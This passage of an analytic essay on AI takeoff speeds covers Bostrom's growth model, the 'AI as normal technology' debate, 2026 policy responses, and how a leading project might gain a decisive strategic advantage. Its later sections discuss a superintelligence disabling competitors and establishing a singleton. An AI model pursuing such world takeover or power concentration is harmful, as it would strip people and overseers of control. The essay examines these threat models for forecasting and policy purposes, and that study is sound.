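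Under Bostrom's ratio, even a much gentler obstacle could slow a takeoff down. Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, but recalcitrance rises in proportion to its intelligence. The machine's growing ability to improve itself and the rising recalcitrance cancel out, so intelligence grows by the same amount each month and every doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the machine becomes eight times as intelligent in seven months, which looks explosive, but the tenth doubling takes nearly forty-three years and all ten together take eighty-five. Bostrom works through cases in which recalcitrance is constant or falling, but not one in which it rises like this, although he says that many other trajectories are possible.

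Such a curve is possible, but not necessarily likely. Bengio presented his wall as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to make more than informed guesses. By 2026 he had co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, which treats an intelligence explosion as something governments should prepare for. But his hypothesis shows that a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense would require improving the machine to get harder about as fast as the machine got better at doing it.

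### AI as a normal technology

The most influential recent case for change over decades is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It relies less on this kind of difficulty than on how people adopt new technology. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world through the same gradual process as electricity and the internet, while people and organizations remain in control of it. They offer this as their median expectation and reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

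Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies then turn it into products. Individuals and firms decide whether to use those products, and use spreads through society as organizations, customs and laws adjust. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so a sudden advance in the laboratory doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

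The main historical example is electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who only installed electricity gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed hiring and training. Working out these changes took experiments across many industries.

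Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between having AI and getting much use out of it. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of hours matters more for their argument than the number of users, though both figures are now two years old.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. "AI as Normal Technology" reports that, of about fifty uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, most still relied on decades-old techniques. It also describes a tool for detecting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in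 testing it had partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Experiences like this give hospitals good reason to be cautious about adopting such tools.

Regulation adds to the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as an example, but the EU has postponed those rules, so they cause less delay for now.

Some of their limits affect what AI can learn as well as who uses it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but they have taken more than two decades to develop because each round of learning happens on real roads, where errors can kill people. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may also require experiments on people, and societies won't let AI companies run as many as they like.

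In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow impacts even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. How well a new model performs is therefore not evidence for or against their view. They don't think that AI systems that improve themselves will become superintelligent, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly improves its own ability to make improvements.

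### The reply about early adopters

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis detector, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan today without anyone's permission. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

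Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the evidence on doctors differently. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% is probably largely due to what each survey counted as use. Neither figure measures how much the doctors' decisions changed.

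Alexander and his colleagues have a stronger argument about the AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use their own latest models. If AI can speed up AI research, little prevents these companies from using it that way immediately. Alexander and his colleagues expect this to lead to a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and think the resulting superintelligence could help overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

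They also doubt that the slow progress of self-driving cars reveals a lasting limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The cars needed much more experience because they learned less from each hour, and future systems might learn more. This is a better reply to the point about driving than to the one about medicine, because a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, even if the AI that reads the results needs very few patients.

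### Slow spread and slow growth in capability

Bostrom's curve follows the single most advanced system, so the length of a takeoff doesn't depend on how widely people use AI. A two-year takeoff inside one company would be moderate even if most hospitals took forty years to adopt the technology. If the best system took fifty years to get from human level to strong superintelligence, the takeoff would be slow, even if firms installed each new version within a week.

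Most of the evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* is about how quickly technologies spread. The history of electrification, the hours people spend with chatbots and the caution of hospitals are good reasons to expect the economy to change gradually, but they are compatible with a takeoff of any length. Paul Christiano defined "slow takeoff" by economic growth, so this evidence would count for more under his definition.

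Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect slow progress in AI methods. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, and computing power remains expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations across 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty breaking through in fields that publish more papers, as AI now does. But they say their main argument would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

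They don't accept Bostrom's endpoint either. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and doubt that AI will be more intelligent in any useful sense than people who work with AI. If they are right, there may be no takeoff to measure. According to a forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan expects a gradual path over the next few decades from current systems to something very much like artificial general intelligence, which could do much of the work that people do. But Bostrom's takeoff begins at human-level AI, so a slow approach to that level wouldn't settle how long the takeoff itself would last.

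If AI spreads slowly, legislators may have decades to retrain workers or reform taxes, even if the best AI system improves quickly. But with such quick improvement, they wouldn't have decades to decide who may build that system or what precautions its owners must take. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

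In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use slow diffusion to argue that AI won't cause rapid and widespread job losses. They don't apply this argument to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before causing harm. They note that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which enforcement of the non-proliferation treaty depends on. They prefer to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. That would take new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and they expect some of these targets to be at real risk before the work is done.

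## Moderate takeoff: months or years, and the case for political turbulence

Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, would give people some chance to respond, but not much time to analyse the situation, test different approaches or solve complicated coordination problems (p. 64). He thought there would be too little time for new laws or cooperation between agencies, so people would have to rely on the political systems, surveillance regimes and network security protocols they already had.

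Existing institutions can do a good deal in a few months. A cabinet can invoke emergency powers, a regulator can order a company to hand over documents, and soldiers can guard a data centre. They can do this because the laws, staff and chain of command already exist. People who want a new institution must first agree on its purpose, and during a takeoff the facts would change while they negotiated.

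### Secrecy and state control

Bostrom thinks a moderate takeoff, unlike a slow one, could happen in secret. A small group of insiders might keep it to themselves, as in a covert military research programme. He allows that a company, an academic team or "nine hackers in a basement" might also work in secret.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, lasted about three years, and the American public learned of it only in August 1945. But Soviet spies had passed on details of the bomb before the first test. Bostrom likewise expects that if intelligence agencies took the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, they would probably be watching the most promising private projects. The host state, or a dominant foreign power, could then nationalize or shut down any project that seemed to be starting to take off.

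Governments can seize private companies quickly. In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later. A moderate takeoff would leave time for a similar seizure and lawsuit, though the AI might become considerably more capable before the court ruled.

It is harder to know when to act in a takeoff, because the first sign might be a steeper line on a chart inside one company, whereas anyone can see that a steel mill has stopped. The two remedies also have different effects. Nationalizing a project changes who controls it and may not slow it down at all, while closing a project leaves its competitors running.

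### Digital workers and the protests against them

Bostrom's example of turbulence is a takeoff in which cheap and capable brain emulations, or other digital minds, flood labour markets over several years (p. 65). A firm with one digital accountant could have a thousand as soon as it paid for the computers. Human accountants would lose their jobs or have to accept much lower wages. He imagines laid-off workers holding mass protests and pressing governments to increase unemployment benefits or guarantee every human a living wage. Governments might also levy special taxes on employers who use emulations, or require those employers to pay emulations a minimum wage.

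Benefits and guaranteed incomes help people who have already lost their work, whereas a tax on digital workers slows the replacement of human workers by making digital ones more expensive. Such a tax would be hard to keep up to date. Suppose a human clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year and a digital one costs $20,000, so a tax of $30,000 on each digital clerk removes the saving. If the cost of running a digital clerk then falls to $2,000, the employer saves $18,000 a year by replacing a person, and the legislature has to raise the tax to remove the saving again.

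Relief might become easier to pay for as the takeoff went on. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a hypothetical economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. For eight billion people, the income alone would total $320 trillion, so the world economy would have to be more than fifty times its present size. Growth on that scale would come too late to help the first people who lose their jobs.

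Bostrom thought in 2014 that any relief would be fleeting unless its supporters could somehow build it into permanent power structures. Workers can usually bargain because employers need their labor, but someone whose job a machine already does has none to withhold. Displaced workers could still vote, for as long as their votes mattered. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without the support of wider elites or the public. The protesters in Bostrom's example might therefore have the most influence in the early years, and would need to use it to win guarantees that a later government couldn't easily withdraw.

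The example assumes that employers adopt digital workers quickly. If firms take decades to reorganize, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a two-year takeoff would end before most of the layoffs. The example is also hard to reconcile with what Bostrom says about secrecy, because people can't protest against machines they don't know about. A moderate takeoff could be secret for a year and then turbulent for two, but it couldn't easily be secret and turbulent at the same time.

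### How strong the turbulence claim is

Bostrom says only that moderate takeoffs "could lead to" geopolitical, social and economic turbulence as individuals and groups compete for position. He adds that similar issues can arise in a slow takeoff, but that rapid change in a moderate one may present "special opportunities for small groups" to gain influence out of proportion to their size.

Readers can infer that a moderate takeoff would be the most turbulent kind, though he never says so. A fast takeoff would end before most people could take sides, and a slow one would give institutions decades to adjust. A takeoff lasting a few years would give people time to fight over the outcome, but perhaps not enough to settle it.

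The inference is reasonable but could be wrong. A slow takeoff might cause more upheaval in total, spread over more years. The Industrial Revolution was slow by Bostrom's measure, yet the revolutions of 1848 happened during it. People who expected a fast takeoff might also compete for advantage for years before it began.

Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why small groups might gain so much. Capital income is less evenly distributed than wage income, so replacing labour with machines would widen the gap. The first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Technology might also change too fast for investors to move their money in time, which would ruin some established firms and enrich a few lucky gamblers. Bostrom and colleagues think extreme versions of these outcomes are more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times,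 though they don't claim that any of them is likely.

They see turbulence as mainly harmful. Old agreements might weaken, legislators might rush through bad rules, and useful ones might not keep up with events. They expect more trouble between countries than within them, because international institutions are weaker and well-considered norms typically take years or decades to establish. In the book, Bostrom was less sure that upheaval would be harmful. He thought it might impede a well-organized response or permit solutions more radical than people would accept in calmer times.

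The American banking crisis of 1933 is an example of the better outcome. The government closed the banks in March, Congress created federal deposit insurance in June, and the scheme was insuring deposits by the following January. This also counts against Bostrom's claim that people couldn't build new institutions during a moderate takeoff. But members of Congress had been proposing deposit insurance for decades, so they didn't have to invent it during the crisis. People facing a moderate takeoff might likewise build something new in less than a year if they already had a design and the crisis led enough legislators to vote for it.

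More time doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, because there was one obvious moment after which it would be too late to check. A two-year takeoff might consist of dozens of new models, each slightly better than the last, with no obvious moment to stop. If the first twenty caused no disaster, many people would dismiss warnings about the next one, and businesses that had come to depend on the models would resist any halt. But small steps would let engineers study each model before building its successor, and outsiders would have longer to notice which project looks dangerous.

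### Bostrom's eighteen-month model

Bostrom gives the equations behind his example of a thousandfold gain in a box on pages 75 to 77. They describe growth that accelerates like the curve fitted to world population in 1960, so the last stages of a takeoff would pass very quickly even if the whole takeoff lasted years.

He divides the optimization power applied to an AI into two parts. People outside the system contribute a constant amount, *c*, and the system contributes an amount equal to its own intelligence, *I*. He also assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. While only the outsiders' work matters, the rate of growth is

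d*I*/d*t* = *c* ÷ (1/*I*) = *cI*.

This is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom's doubling time of 18 months, which is roughly in line with past improvements in computer chips and software, makes *c* equal to (ln 2)/18, or about 0.039 per month. When the system's own work counts as well, the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

At the crossover, the system does as much of the work as everybody else together, so *I* = *c*. Bostrom gives the results from this point without the steps in between. The easiest way to obtain them is to follow the system's share of the work, *s* = *I*/(*c* + *I*). Differentiating *s* and substituting the equation above gives

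d*s*/d*t* = *cs*.

The share therefore doubles every 18 months, just as capability did at first. It is one half at the crossover, so it reaches one exactly 18 months later. But the outsiders are still contributing *c*, and the system's share can equal one only if *I* is infinite. With *t* in months after the crossover, the full solution is

*I*/*c* = 1/(2^(1 − *t*/18) − 1).

| Capability, with the crossover as 1 | Months after the crossover | Time taken by the latest doubling |
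|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 months |
| 4 | 12.2 | 4.7 months |
| 8 | 14.9 | 2.7 months |
| 16 | 16.4 | 1.5 months |
| 32 | 17.2 | About three and a half weeks |
| 1,024 | 17.97 | Less than a day |

Bostrom says a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, but the equation gives 17.97 months. At 17.9 months, the gain is only about 260-fold, and the rest takes about two more days. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, and he says the model would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing.

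The takeoff starts before the crossover, so it lasts longer than the 18 months that follow it. Suppose a machine at the human baseline does an eighth of the work of improving itself, and the same equation already applies. Its share has to double twice to reach one half, which takes 36 months. With the 18 months after the crossover, the whole takeoff lasts four and a half years.

The model gives a moderate takeoff because Bostrom assumed that capability was already doubling every 18 months. If it had been doubling every six months, everything in the table would happen three times as fast. The last stretch would take a few days only if capability were already doubling every few days before the crossover.

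The slow start is a problem for governments. After a year, the machine is nearly four times as capable as it was at the crossover, which might not look like an emergency. Almost all of the thousandfold gain comes in the remaining six months. If legislators began work at the crossover and took as long as the EU did with its AI Act, their law would enter into force almost two years too late.

### A century of progress in ten years

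In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their estimate is for technology in general rather than the duration of a takeoff, but politicians would face much the same shortage of time.

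They estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort multiplies by five each year after it matches human effort, or about ten millionfold in a decade. That leaves a wide margin for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the scenario depends on chips and software continuing to improve greatly for another ten years.

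To show what this might be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within twenty-four hours would have led to a very different and much riskier course.

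MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that decision-making would suffer because human thought and institutional schedules would lag behind technological change. If everything sped up equally, people would make the same decisions sooner. They compare the lag to living through the century at its normal speed with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections would still come every few years, and new treaties might still take years to negotiate.

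This supports Bostrom's view that people would have to rely on existing institutions, but those institutions might not stay as slow as they are now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could broker agreements, check whether countries were keeping to them and advise officials. Two rival governments might let AI delegates exchange secrets during a negotiation, report only the final deal and then forget the rest. Officials would need access to such tools, and when the paper appeared, civil servants on sensitive work in Britain and the United States couldn't easily use the best public models. Governments could change their procurement rules now, which might save months later.

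Bostrom says how much advance preparation would be worth in a fast or a slow takeoff, but not in a moderate one. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly fill this gap by asking which problems people could safely leave to a later superintelligence. They think designing new drugs by hand can wait, because an AI will soon do it better. They think people need to work earlier on preventing a small group from seizing power, because the group might use an earlier, weaker AI to do it and would then control whatever came next.

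Some agreements are also possible only before anybody knows who will win. The paper's example is a promise between the United States and China to share power whichever of them builds superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's laid-off workers, who would more easily get a guaranteed income from people who didn't yet know whether they would need one themselves.

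MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a series of modest advances would never persuade enough people that something serious had begun. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. This is close to Bostrom's crossover. In his model, a trigger at one half leaves 18 months and a trigger at one quarter leaves 36, so governments that need three years should choose the lower one. In practice, AI's share of research labour would be much harder to measure than *s* is in the model.

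They also discuss ways to gain time. Mandatory safety tests could slow the fastest period, though probably only with international agreement. They suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier, too. If researchers used up the easy software improvements now, the AI would have fewer left to find when it took over the work, and the fastest period might be slower. This could lengthen a takeoff, but it would also leave people fewer years to prepare.

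### Political responses in 2026

From July to December 2026, companies and governments responded to the possibility that AI progress would soon become much faster. Their actions give some idea of what existing institutions can produce in about five months. They don't prove that a takeoff is under way, since people also respond to forecasts, accidents and elections.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow all the leading developers together, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop some. The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total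 later reached 1,171. They were asking for the kind of new system that Bostrom thought people couldn't build once a moderate takeoff had started.

The White House responded with a simpler measure, a voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It was one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Large companies already have auditors and board committees, so the accord applied an existing system to AI.

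Nobody can enforce the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm also describes two efforts with more legal force, both using older laws that Congress didn't write with AI in mind. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and officials began to discuss whether existing liability law could hold such companies accountable.

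Five days after the signing, Trump also announced a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. He had just ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't refer to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A president can evidently set up a committee within days, so Bostrom's claim about new institutions is too strong if it covers committees. The claim is more plausible for bodies that can force companies to comply, which would usually need a new law.

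The accord itself took longer to put into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, six months after the employees' statement. In Bostrom's model, an AI becomes only about 1.7 times as capable in the six months after the crossover. A response on this timetable would therefore arrive early enough, but it would rely on promises that the companies could break.

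Congress would have to pass anything stronger. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' work. They add that the states may move faster than Congress.

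Companies and their regulators also jockeyed for advantage. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned that AI companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that kept competitors out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new legislation on 30 November, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside his company. This resembles the competition for position that Bostrom had in mind, but it is weak evidence that rapid change causes turbulence, because committee chairs defend their territory and companies lobby for favourable rules in quiet years too.

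Diplomats also moved quickly but settled little. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two presidents met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would discuss how to test advanced models and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the meeting on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

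None of these reported measures limits how fast either country develops AI. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September that China had already dismissed the American companies' talk of pacing as a "Cold War tactic". A limit would be much harder to agree on because each country would have to believe that the other was keeping to it, whereas a warning channel is useful even if they distrust each other. The contrast fits Bostrom's expectation that people would have some chance to respond but would struggle with complicated coordination problems.

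Companies have the same difficulty with one another. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, but that every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a common yardstick for a coordinated slowdown. A shared measure might help companies agree on a limit, though they would still need a reason to trust one another's figures.

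Amodei's November proposal is more detailed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main parts, including safety tests that would let the government block a model, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. Such evaluators would make a secret takeoff harder. Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

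A wait of that length would have little effect early in Bostrom's model, when a doubling takes more than seven months anyway, but it would have a large effect near the end, when doublings take days or hours. If each model were twice as capable as the one before, ten doublings would take at least 20 to 30 months. The takeoff would still be moderate, but its last stage would take longer than a few weeks. The rule would be less effective if a single new model could be ten times as capable as its predecessor, or if a company could keep improving a model without officially replacing it.

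Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the proposal but thinks the slowdown would have to last many years to make the risks very small. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI. He also thinks China is behind by much less time than the slowdown would need to last, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about acting alone. It argues that Chinese companies learn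 so much by following American ones that they would probably slow down too, so the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily losing its lead.

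## Competitors: race leads compared with takeoff durations

A country that slows down its own AI companies gives up some of its lead, and how much it can safely give up depends partly on how long a takeoff would last. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it achieve complete world domination (p. 78). He first compares the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff. If a project begins its takeoff six months before its nearest rival and the takeoff lasts a week, it will finish before the rival starts. If the takeoff lasts five years, the two projects' takeoffs will overlap for four and a half years.

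Two takeoffs overlap only if the leader's head start is shorter than the leader's takeoff. The head start is the time between the two projects reaching the human baseline, so a company's lead today matters only if it lasts until then. Bostrom concludes that an overlap is highly unlikely in a fast takeoff and highly likely in a slow one, while a moderate takeoff "could easily go either way" (p. 82).

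The leader's head start could grow or shrink along the way (p. 79). Rivals can copy the leader's ideas, which helps them catch up, but a rival that falls too far behind may no longer be able to use the leader's advances. The leader might also sabotage its competitors or prevent leaks. Bostrom adds that an AI might keep secrets better than a company, because its parts wouldn't have interests of their own and rivals couldn't bribe them or hire them away.

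### Six technology races

To estimate typical head starts, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for their military or symbolic value (pp. 80–81). They include the ICBM, a missile that can reach another continent, and the MIRV, a missile payload of several warheads, each with its own target.

| Technology | Leader | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|---|
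| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human launch | Soviet Union | 1 |
| ICBM | United States | 4 |
| MIRV | United States | 60 |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as success. The United States tested a fusion bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design 36 months later. But the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and counting that one would cut the gap to nine months. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute flight, which didn't reach orbit. The first American orbit came ten months after Gagarin's.

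Bostrom's figures make it easy to check how many followers would have started before a leader's takeoff of a given length ended.

| Length of the leader's takeoff | Races that overlap | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | None | 0 of 6 |
| Six weeks | Human launch | 1 of 6 |
| Twelve months | Human launch, satellite launch, ICBM | 3 of 6 |
| Four years | The same three and the fusion bomb | 4 of 6 |
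| Ten years | All | 6 of 6 |

The counts fit Bostrom's conclusions. None of the gaps is between four months and three years, so a takeoff of any length in that range would overlap in exactly half of the races. His conclusion that it could go "either way" therefore fits a large part of the moderate class. The worst fit is a six-week takeoff, which he counts as fast in this chapter although it is long enough for one of the six followers to have started.

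Six cases are too few to establish a probability. Even if they were independent random draws, three overlaps out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. They aren't independent, because the same two countries ran all six races. Rockets from their missile programmes also launched the satellites and the astronauts, so the three short gaps partly come from one close contest.

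The table of overlaps also covers only the nearest follower. Britain tested its first fission bomb seven years after the United States, and China nineteen years after, so even a ten-year takeoff would have ended before China began. The gaps between private companies may be quite different from those between superpowers, which could spend enormous sums and run large spy networks.

Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison for AI because they don't require new factories. Academics published two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s, and the academics didn't know they were several years behind. An AI project's rivals might not know they were behind either, in which case they would have no particular reason to hurry or pool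 their efforts.

His best argument about fast takeoffs, which doesn't depend on counting past races, is that two projects would need an unusual coincidence, or deliberate coordination, to reach human level within days of each other. Better surveillance might shorten the gaps between projects, but some will still have better staff or luckier ideas. A rival that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely (p. 82).

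A long lead doesn't automatically let the leader control everyone else. The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months, and the Soviet Union still built its own bomb. A superintelligence might use a lead of that length more effectively.

### How overlapping takeoffs can still have one winner

Bostrom thinks it matters less whether two takeoffs overlap than how close the projects are in capability when they finish. In his example on page 82, a takeoff lasts twelve months, with the crossover at the end of month nine, and the leader has a six-month head start.

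| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the human baseline | Still below it |
| 6 | Halfway through its takeoff | Reaches the human baseline |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Three months into its takeoff |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Six months into its takeoff |
| 15 | | Would reach the crossover |
| 18 | | Would reach strong superintelligence |

The takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader finishes three months before the follower would reach the crossover. Bostrom says this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable its competitors and make its lead permanent. It could then set up what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI.

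The example has a simple general form. Let *a* be the time from the human baseline to the crossover, *b* the time from the crossover to strong superintelligence, and *L* the head start. The leader finishes at time *a* + *b*, and the follower reaches the crossover at *L* + *a*. The leader therefore finishes before the follower's crossover if

*a* + *b* < *L* + *a*, or *b* < *L*.

The time a project takes to reach the crossover doesn't change the effect of a given head start. If a project took fifteen years to get from human level to the crossover and three months to get from there to superintelligence, a six-month head start would have the same effect as it does in Bostrom's one-year takeoff. His expectation that no project in a slow takeoff would have an overwhelming lead therefore holds only if progress is fairly even. He accepts that the gap between projects tends to widen when a takeoff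 starts slowly and then accelerates, as it does between two cyclists after the first has passed the top of a hill.

The leader can also get far ahead when *b* is longer than *L*. If two projects follow Bostrom's eighteen-month growth model six months apart, the leader is about 1.5 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover, and about 270 times as capable when it completes its thousandfold gain almost eighteen months later. Even with a one-month head start, it would end up about 40 times as capable. The model leaves out spying and shared research, which would narrow the gap.

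In a fast takeoff, one project would almost certainly finish before any other reached human level. If its nearest rival were four months behind, the leading project would have nearly four months to turn its intelligence into power before the rival reached that level. In a moderate takeoff, whether a project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on both its head start and the length of the last part of the takeoff. A slow takeoff makes such an advantage less likely because rivals have years to copy one another, but one project could still gain it if the last part were short.

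### Hoarded ideas and shrinking leads

Hanson's objection that one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world also applies to these single-winner scenarios. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to answer the objection without assuming a sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move ten to a hundred times faster, and called that a soft takeoff. A transition that once took a century would then take one to ten years, which falls mostly within Bostrom's moderate category. He still put the chance that a single project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

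He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. He quantifies this with chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world in 1910. If technology advances ten times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead used to, and if it advances a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

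A reader objected that Germany's 1939 army relied on international trade that didn't exist in 1910, so it might have collapsed soon after arriving in that year. A leading AI company could have a similar weakness, because it would need other firms to supply its chips and electricity. Its lead in software might give it less of an advantage than the comparison with old armies implies.

Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get so far ahead without making discoveries faster than all its rivals combined. Every project can use the ideas that others make public and its own private ones. The project with the most private ideas can therefore use more ideas than any rival, even if the rivals together discover far more. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would remain much the same. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the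 Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to test a bomb. He also thought investors or governments could support a leading project for years, so it wouldn't have to sell its discoveries.

Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought a whole economy leaks more secrets than a single AI project, and he was imagining secrecy that lasted a few years at most.

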